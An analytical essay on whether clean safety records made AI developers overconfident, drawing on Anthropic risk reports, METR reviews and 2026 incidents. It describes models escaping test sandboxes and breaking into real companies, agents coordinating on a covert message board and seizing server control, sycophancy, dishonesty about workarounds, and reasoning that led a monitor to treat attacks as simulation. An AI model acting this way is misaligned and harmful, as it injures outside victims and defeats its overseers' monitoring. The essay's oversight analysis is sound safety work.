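Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the first version of the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for later reports. They assessed Claude Opus 4 and compared it with its immediate predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. They expected people to use Opus 4 more widely and give it more access, but mostly for kinds of work that Sonnet 3.7 or earlier models had already done.

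In a footnote to the pilot, Anthropic made an exception for a misaligned model that might behave well only because it had not yet been in a situation where acting on its goals made sense, but said this would take "implausibly strong situational awareness". By February the exception had moved into the main text, next to the statement that the argument couldn't cover every future model. In the pilot, Anthropic also acknowledged that its team couldn't agree on a precise probability of disaster and expected models in the fairly near future to be capable of deliberately subverting many of its tests and safeguards.

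In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview, whose lead over Opus 4.6 was larger than the usual gap between new and old models. Anthropic said that it therefore gave the evidence from earlier models less weight than before. The argument from earlier models requires this adjustment, and it's a good sign that Anthropic made it for a model that it was already using internally and had made available to some customers.

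The change also affected particular ratings. For each of several ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, Anthropic had rated how much different factors reduced the danger. In February, it rated the model's apparent lack of motive as a strong reason not to fear that the model would deliberately do poor safety research or poison the training data of future models. In April, it rated this as only a moderate reason in both cases. The rating fell from moderate to weak for a third danger, that the model might run an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's computers.

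Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but also its riskiest. It misbehaved less often than earlier models, but it was more capable and worked more independently, so its misbehaviour could do more harm. Anthropic concluded that it would have to improve its risk controls faster to keep risk low. A developer that looked only at how often its models misbehaved would have seen its record improve and might have concluded that it didn't need to improve its controls faster.

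The monitoring had also become good enough to detect very rare behaviour. It found the model being dishonest about how it had worked around an obstacle, or trying to make this harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 of its outputs. This is some evidence that Anthropic can detect unusual behaviour, although nobody knows how many cases the monitors missed.

The August 2026 report covered Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), reconstructs the report's reasoning. Anthropic still argued that it had trained its earlier models in similar ways, would have detected severe misalignment if it were widespread, and had seen none. But it now said explicitly that much of the case depended on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight.

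| Report | Main models assessed | Role of earlier models in the argument | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Partial reassurance | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Part of the first of three main claims about its goals | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Some evidence, with less weight than before | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
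| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | One of several reasons to doubt widespread severe misalignment | Low |

On this scale, "low" is a worse rating than "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a news story on Webull, a trading platform, the company said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the more conservative rating because of uncertainty.

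That is the kind of allowance for a mistaken assessment that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommended. An incident that makes people doubt the argument can raise the estimated risk considerably even if nobody has found the flaw.

### What outside reviewers made of the reasoning

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed a different part of the February report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating scientific research. Such automation could speed up progress dangerously. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it.

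The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. METR also noted that the survey's title and wording might have encouraged reassuring answers.

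Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly said that it didn't. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Questioning only the people who give worrying answers can only make the results more reassuring, because anyone who underestimated the model gets no chance to reconsider.

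METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because of METR's own tests and partly because of the model's record since release. People had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. A clean record is much better evidence here than in the argument about hidden goals, because a model that could do the work of a whole scientific field would be hard to overlook, and many users would have good reason to publicize it.

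However, this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. METR judged that the conclusion was right but that the company hadn't shown it. People usually find it hard to separate these two questions, as Dillon and Tinsley's experiment with mission managers showed.

METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants to restrict this power in future to removing sensitive information.

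In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the August report claim by claim. He agrees that widespread severe misalignment in current models would probably have been noticed, but doubts that Anthropic's monitoring deserves as much trust as the company gives it. His best evidence is that Anthropic overlooked unintended internet access in one of its own evaluations and found it only when events at OpenAI led it to recheck its records.

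The argument from earlier models depends on Anthropic being good at noticing failures in general, and it didn't notice this one. That doesn't show it would also miss a model with dangerous goals, since watching a test environment is a different job from watching staff use a model.

Mowshowitz objects more generally to Anthropic's claim that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if a model had widespread hidden misalignment. Such misalignment would already have got past the tests and the monitors. That would mean both were much worse than Anthropic had believed, so it couldn't count on them to limit the damage.

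He also points out that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. A model that was good enough at concealment would make the clean record, the tests and the monitoring all unreliable, so they are not three independent reasons for confidence.

The LessWrong post summarises much of Anthropic's reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". This reasoning is valid if evidence of a problem would probably have turned up had there been one. The post describes many of the arguments as hand-wavy, but welcomes Anthropic's attempt to make them explicit and raises the possibility that empirical research simply has to work this way.

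### OpenAI's release decisions

Anthropic's reports explain how a developer justifies a release on paper. Two episodes at OpenAI show what can carry weight in the decision itself.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing passages of text. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for fake news and spam, so it released only the smallest of four versions at first. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI wrote then that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

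OpenAI had other reasons for the wider release, including research by outside partners and the ability of others to build similar models. But it did cite a clean record as one reason, and it was poor at detecting misuse, since spam doesn't show which model wrote it.

In 2025, OpenAI's statement of principles described its caution over GPT-2 as disproportionate for such a weak model. Miles Brundage, who had worked on releasing GPT-2, objected that the release had been gradual and had followed the same iterative approach that the company now favoured. He accepted that releasing the full model at once would probably have been fine, but did not accept that this made it responsible given what people knew in 2019.

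Brundage's distinction between the quality of a decision and its result matters to any developer with a clean record. If nothing goes wrong after a cautious release, people can easily conclude that the caution was unnecessary. Unless someone judges the decision separately from its result, each uneventful release becomes a reason to be less careful with the next.

The other episode involved a much smaller change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was very sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

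In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the new version had done well on its standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

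Good results outweighed a warning here, but they were results for the new version, not a record of earlier releases. OpenAI doesn't say in its account that past success made anyone careless, and a company with no record could have made the same mistake. The case resembles the shuttle accidents in where the burden of proof fell. Much like the shuttle engineers, the testers suspected that something was wrong but had no measurement to prove it.

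The users' approval was also misleading because people tend to enjoy flattery. A more sycophantic model may therefore score better in a trial that measures whether users like it. More data of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident.

### How repeated approvals weaken vigilance

The people responsible for noticing failures can become less attentive as a safe record grows. Claude Code requires its users, including Anthropic's own staff, to approve many commands before it runs them. Anthropic admitted in February that this review appeared weak "against even simple attempts" to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It thought reviewers probably weren't very cautious because they almost never found anything malicious. Most staff had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

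This is the clearest admission in these documents that a clean record can weaken a control, but it is only the company's explanation of what it saw. Staff might also approve bad commands because they are in a hurry, or because a command is too complicated to check in the few seconds they spend on it.

Each employee may be behaving sensibly. If one command in a million is malicious and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a person would spend about 2,800 hours reading for every malicious command. Almost nobody would do that for long. But the company as a whole may run millions of commands, so malicious ones could come up regularly even though no individual can expect to see one.

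People seem to regain some of the lost attention when a new model arrives. In the pilot, Anthropic wrote that employees tend to use a new model more cautiously in its first few days and are especially inclined to report problems. It expected this early use to be one of the main ways it would discover an attempt at sabotage. If a model caused no trouble in its first week, people would therefore be less careful with it by its second month, just as they were giving it more important work. They may be watching least during the months that add most to its clean record.

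People outside the company also become more willing to let the agent work alone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

That could be complacency, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have stopped checking every step because they had learned to follow the work as a whole and step in when it went wrong. This could well be a better way to catch ordinary mistakes, but it would be worse for catching a single harmful command, which could do its damage before anyone stepped in.

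The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience. Those who use a tool hundreds of times may have trusted it more from the start, so the figures can't show how much of the difference in approval habits comes from a run of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

### Whether clean records have made developers overconfident

Anthropic and OpenAI have both relied in writing on clean records, as has METR. This alone doesn't show that any of them became overconfident, because relying on a record is reasonable if the confidence matches the evidence.

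The employee survey is the best evidence that Anthropic was overconfident, because the company claimed more than the answers could support. But the overconfidence seems to have come from a badly designed questionnaire and a one-sided follow-up. Nothing in METR's review suggests that the people who ran the survey were relying on past success.

Anthropic's use of the argument from earlier models is less consistent with overconfidence. It gave the argument less weight when a new model differed more from the last, and it raised its estimate of the risk after incidents. It also replaced its internal monitors with more capable ones as its models improved. A company made complacent by success would probably have neglected these steps.

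The timing of both corrections leaves some doubt, however, because Anthropic made them after obvious events, first an unusually large jump in capability and then a series of public incidents. Airlines also improved after alarming events, but not after near misses that looked harmless. Nobody knows how the August report would have read if the incidents had stayed hidden, and each month without a known incident would have made the argument look a little stronger.

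The August report also included a control failure unrelated to hidden goals. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the filters had been off for eleven months. Complacency can explain a missing safeguard only if someone decided to relax it because of its record, and the safeguard's absence alone doesn't show that.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and it introduced an "auto mode" in which a classifier, a model trained to recognise risky actions, makes many of these decisions instead. By April, Anthropic was using either this kind of classifier or a sandbox for its most autonomous internal agents. It thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two, although it expected them to reduce the risk slightly.

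Anthropic's classifier may well be an improvement, since it replaced a control that people had largely stopped using properly. But the approval rate alone couldn't have shown whether people were reviewing requests carefully. People may approve nearly everything because the requests are harmless or because they have stopped reading them. To find out which, a company would have to slip some harmful requests in among the real ones.

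## What the 2026 incidents showed about apparently clean records

Companies rarely recheck a clean safety record. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both rechecked theirs after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Both found failures that nobody had noticed at the time, or whose importance nobody had understood.

Most of these failures happened in training or tests, so a count of safe releases would not have included them. But developers rely on isolation to keep models at those stages away from the outside world, and until July outsiders had little reason to doubt that it was working.

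### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of how well they could exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox with no direct internet access, and left out the filters it puts around its public products to measure the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. Many copies of this model, called agents, worked on separate tasks. During training in May, agents had started leaving one another notes on an internal server meant for supplying software, and the notes grew into a message board.

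In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence of events.

| Date | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Its account mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were using the board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test run didn't need to stop |
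| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
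| 19–20 July | An alert showed suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* more bluntly describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and its account seems fair. The breach came more than six weeks after the first sighting of forbidden internet access, and on 5 July the company had proof that its agents would take over a server to achieve their goals. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had used, but the agents still tended to look for others, and they were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

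The decision of 27 June is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons, and an alert about attacks by agents is easy to dismiss during a test of their ability to attack. The responders had found the message board, yet OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about it, or grasp its significance, when they approved repairs a week later. Vaughan found that information was lost between levels of the organization at NASA in the same way.

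Tolerating an anomaly may also do more damage with AI than it did with the shuttle, because models can learn from the anomaly during training. OpenAI was still training its models while the message board and the route to the internet were open. It later found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, which probably made them more likely to think of a message board. The agents that built a new board on 8 July had trained during that period.

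OpenAI's discovery of the breach also depended a good deal on luck. The alert of 19 July concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure that had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already detected its intruder and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI, whose server name appeared in its investigation. But if Hugging Face had been less watchful and the agents had attacked OpenAI's infrastructure less, OpenAI's record might have seemed clean for much longer.

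OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after learning what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach, did not prevent it.

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises by two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators studied how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July, which excludes both the first sighting in May and the discovery in July.

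### Anthropic's search of its old tests

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and by 24 July it had found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

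All three cases came from exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. In each exercise, Claude was told to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access. The connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and got into a database of customer or other production records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then realised that the target was real and stopped.

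Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed any of this, nor had the first two of the three victims Anthropic managed to contact. The earliest of the three cases dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its systems would have caught the incidents. That seems right for the systems Anthropic had at the time, since the company acknowledges that real-time monitoring and a closer reading of the logs would have helped.

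The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that it had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and that the agents missed a set from runs with internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including ordinary training and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

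That result is much stronger evidence than the lack of reported incidents before July, because it came from a deliberate search. Its strength still depends on the quality of the search. Finding all four known incidents is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that catches only 47% of them, and the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like. But even that method would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one of five further incidents, if its chances of missing each were independent. Many undiscovered break-ins of a similar kind are therefore unlikely. The search wasn't designed to find misbehaviour that never involved the internet.

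Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and it took some comfort that its most recent model had stopped on its own. When researchers later reran that model from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. The model may have stopped by luck the first time, and Anthropic had initially counted this in its favour, much as people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments gave managers credit for missions that succeeded by luck.

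Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real. It was most worried about Mythos 5, which kept attacking even after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

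One of Anthropic's monitors would also have missed the case. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic's other monitors and filters did better, but a record can stay clean when it shouldn't if a model's explanations mislead the monitor.

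### Why three in 141,006 is not a failure rate

These counts don't give a reliable rate at which Claude breaks into real companies. Counting the three incidents gives about one in 47,000 tests, and counting the six runs involved doubles the rate to one in 23,500. But four of those runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company, so they are hardly independent trials. The first search also missed a relevant set of transcripts, one of which contained a break-in.

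Four incidents in the wider search's 481 million transcripts would be a rate of one in 120 million. That is thousands of times lower than the July rate because Anthropic added an enormous number of transcripts in which a break-in was very unlikely, not because Claude became that much safer.

A meaningful failure rate would include only runs in which the connection was open, Claude had instructions to attack something, and its intended target was missing or out of reach. Anthropic hasn't published how many runs met all three conditions. There may have been very few, in which case the models' failure rate could have been high.

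Anthropic's attempts to recreate the incidents suggest that a low incident rate can reflect a lack of opportunity to do harm. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Researchers designed the exercise to tempt the models, so 80% isn't the rate in ordinary use. But a model that attacked outsiders 80% of the time when it had the opportunity would still have a very low incident rate if those opportunities were rare. A developer that relied on that rate would underestimate the risk of giving the model more opportunities.

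### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

The most striking failure outside the hacking tests came from missing filters rather than a misbehaving model. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to produce training data. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which quotes Anthropic's August risk report. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

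A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so dangerous requests left no alerts for anyone to review. The chance of detecting such requests on these platforms was therefore close to zero, and eleven months without an alert was not evidence of safety.

The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic first noticed the gap. To find out what had happened during the gap, the company had to go back to the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and contractors whose job was to try to make the models misbehave had produced another 378. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen contractor transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

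This is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the rest, because Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got hired to do that kind of adversarial testing. Thirty harmless transcripts are compatible with nearly one in ten of that group being harmful. Anthropic still considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

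Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms only when an outsider reported it in April. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was available to them without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access to the model within 90 minutes of finding out.

Anthropic's February risk report, published while the filter gap was open, did not treat these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since revised its February rating for the worse and concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely. That inference is right, because discovering one failure that monitoring could not have caught is a reason to trust the rest of the monitored record less, even if the failure did no harm.

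### What the September disclosures establish

More cases emerged as people kept looking. In July, CTech carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's review had found further incidents, which one source described as limited in scope. By September, outside researchers had found traces of OpenAI's agents on public web pages that anyone could have read while the company's record still looked clean. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. On text-sharing sites, researchers found more than 100 messages from agents coordinating on a question about cancer statistics.

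Later that month, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes from unnamed sources. It includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, so it doesn't mean there were tens of thousands of break-ins. Some of the incidents occurred when testers were deliberately trying to make models misbehave, and most have caused no known harm outside the companies.

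Running many tests can produce a total like this even if misbehaviour is uncommon. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it couldn't solve any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. Nobody can use the total to compare developers or tell whether models are getting worse without knowing how many tests the companies ran and what they counted.

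If the sources are right, however, the public had seen only a small part of what the companies had to investigate. Some confirmed cases also affected real people. OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and got into an Australian government website.

The incident Google disclosed that month is much better supported, because Google confirmed it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during another of Irregular's exercises. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two. In each case, it stopped once it had identified the company as real.

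Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, but Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. For about seven weeks, an outsider comparing AI developers would have counted Google among the few with no known breach of this kind. A public record omits failures that a company doesn't disclose as well as those nobody notices, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety.

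These disclosures provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Irregular attributes the breaches in its tests at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to a single issue (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026), so they are mostly evidence of one faulty set-up rather than of carelessness at four developers. The Hugging Face breach had a different cause. So did a case at the UK AI Security Institute, which hadn't told the models in its own tests to stay off the internet (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

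The shared fault shows how one unchecked assumption can make several companies' records look clean at once. Each developer could see that its competitors had no breaches from this kind of test, and might have taken that as evidence that the tests were safe. But it would have been relying on a mistake made by the supplier they shared.

### The January break-in and the February risk report

The break-in that Anthropic found last bears most directly on its published reasoning. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that its assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, consistently pursued goals in Opus 4.6, but the transcript of the break-in was already in the company's files.

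A critic could say that this disproves the report, because Anthropic argued partly from the absence of warning signs and had missed one. The report had also judged the model's overeagerness unlikely to contribute to any of the catastrophes it considered. Anthropic has since written that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of such known faults can be.

In the company's defence, the report's claim covered only goals that the model would pursue consistently and hide. Anthropic found that the models in all four incidents were trying to finish the exercise they had been given and did not try to conceal what they did. The January model attacked outsiders after failing to abort its task, which a model with a hidden goal would be unlikely to do. Anthropic may therefore not class the incident as the kind of misalignment that its report ruled out. The report also allowed for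 rare, undiscovered misbehaviour in unfamiliar settings, and the model that broke in was an early version, not the one Anthropic released.

Anthropic has the better case on the wording, because the incident doesn't contradict the claim about hidden goals, and a single test run was never likely to reveal much about them. But the argument also depended on Anthropic being good at noticing serious misconduct, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice this incident. A break-in at a real company is far more conspicuous than a model subtly distorting safety research. If evidence of the break-in could sit unread in a log, the absence of any sign of distorted research is weaker evidence than it seemed in February.

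Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude much more closely than it read test logs, so the damage to the argument is limited. METR (2026) had also given some warning in its review of the company's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It noted minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected, and worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. The January case was more serious than those METR had in mind, and Anthropic has examined it less thoroughly than the other three. METR is due to investigate all four.

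### Whether past success caused the lapses

These cases are good evidence that a record can look clean because nobody noticed the failures. In OpenAI's case, people also discounted warnings they did notice. Neither finding establishes that earlier successes made anyone careless.

Statements from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that both companies carried over assumptions from weaker models, which the statistics of changing systems give reason to avoid. Anthropic says that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk, and that it has to change this way of thinking as models become more capable. It started running such tests in February 2025, when its models were much less capable. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, and that it had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on staff coding rather than on research tests.

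Outside security specialists who build groups of AI agents told Axios that such escapes were nothing new (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026). They were surprised that the developers had no controls to detect an escape as it happened. A developer that judged the risk only from its own uneventful tests would have neglected the base rate suggested by earlier escapes. But the companies may have known about those escapes and been slow to respond.

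More ordinary explanations fit the incidents at least as well. The experts in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable security mistakes. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other, a software setting disabled more than it should have, and OpenAI's teams didn't share what they knew. New companies with no record to trust often make mistakes like these. OpenAI also reacted more strongly to the compromise of 5 July than NASA did to most of the early seal damage before Challenger, though OpenAI restarted the tests too soon.

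The hacking incidents are also an imperfect guide to how safe released models are. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that its cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A developer could reasonably argue that its record in public deployments is still good, since the failures occurred where it had deliberately removed these protections. That argument assumes the protections are always on when they should be, but for eleven months Anthropic's biological filters were not always on when they should have been.

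An investigator can't tell complacency from ordinary error without knowing what people were thinking. The staff on call on 27 June might have let the test continue because dozens of similar alerts had proved harmless, or because they lacked the authority to stop it. OpenAI hasn't said how many such alerts it dismissed in the preceding months, or how many were harmless, so outsiders can't tell how unreasonable the decision looked at the time.

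A competitor's disaster prompted Anthropic to search its logs, and it found its first three incidents within a day. The oldest had been there since April, so the company could have run the same search in May. It may not have done so because earlier tests had gone well, because it believed the connection was closed, or because nobody was responsible for reading old logs.

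## Practices that guard against overconfidence and the evidence for them

Most practices that guard against overconfidence make people look, count or stop at times set in advance, even when nobody is worried. Some correct a developer's estimate of the risk, while others keep its staff watchful after a long run of good results. The evidence comes mostly from other industries, small experiments and developers' accounts of their own reforms. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI developers that use these practices have fewer serious failures.

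### Limits set in advance

Before the Challenger accident, NASA kept deciding how much seal damage was acceptable after seeing how much the shuttle had survived. Writing down a limit beforehand makes it harder to do this.

The simplest such limit is an exposure cap, which fixes how many users or tasks a model can have before the next decision. Under confidence bootstrapping, the cap grows in proportion to the safe record. A cap prevents a developer from greatly expanding use on the basis of a small safe record, and it limits the damage if the developer is wrong. But a capped trial is likely to miss rare failures. A trial of 1,000 jobs would almost certainly produce at least one failure if the failure rate were 1%, but would have only about a 10% chance of doing so if the rate were one in 10,000.

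Many developers set limits based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards during development too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of developers' policies. A record of safe deployments doesn't change what a model can do, so it can't directly weaken a capability threshold, but it could still influence which safeguards a developer considers sufficient.

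Stopping rules specify what staff must do when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one for the most severe alerts from its monitors. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff who let the test run continue on 27 June would have had to show that nothing was wrong, whereas NASA's managers had put the burden of proof on the engineers who wanted to stop.

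A rule like this still depends on people meeting the deadline. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a way round its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI may not have classed the alert as one of the most severe. The company can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so any long delay would probably come from deciding whether to give that order.

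Developers can also limit how long a model keeps trying. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach. Most of the trouble came from agents that had put in enormous effort. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task seems impossible.

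A safety case can lapse when the model or its use changes, which guards against applying an old record to a different system. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that OpenAI's September guidelines require a plan for pausing all affected training as soon as somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI must consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. Under the release process OpenAI described in November, the company can also stop training or hold back a model if the evidence at a safety review is insufficient.

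Someone still has to decide whether a change is big enough to matter. Numerical triggers leave less room for argument. For example, Anthropic's list of changes that would put its February assessment in doubt includes a fivefold increase in reinforcement learning. Who can waive a limit also matters, as NASA showed when it repeatedly waived a constraint on launches.

### Searching old transcripts

A stopping rule works only if someone notices the event that should trigger it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before July the company monitored some high-risk tests but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. Sampling works well for measuring common misbehaviour but often misses rare incidents. If four transcripts in a collection contain a break-in and reviewers read a random 5% of the collection, there is an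 81% chance that they will miss all four.

A routine search covers the whole collection of transcripts at regular intervals, and again whenever the company learns of a new kind of failure. AI models do most of the reading. The practice depends on good records, and OpenAI's guidelines call for storing transcripts of reinforcement learning, tests and internal use in a form that nobody can alter. OpenAI also says that it looks for incidents without waiting for staff to report them, and investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm.

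The best evidence for such searches is that when Anthropic searched, it found break-ins that its other controls had missed. In a less dramatic case in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring systems on which it trains its models) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Anthropic had already been reviewing these environments, but it was producing them faster than it could check them.

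Searching takes computing power and people's time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's new live monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its total computing the monitoring covers, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (The Next Web).

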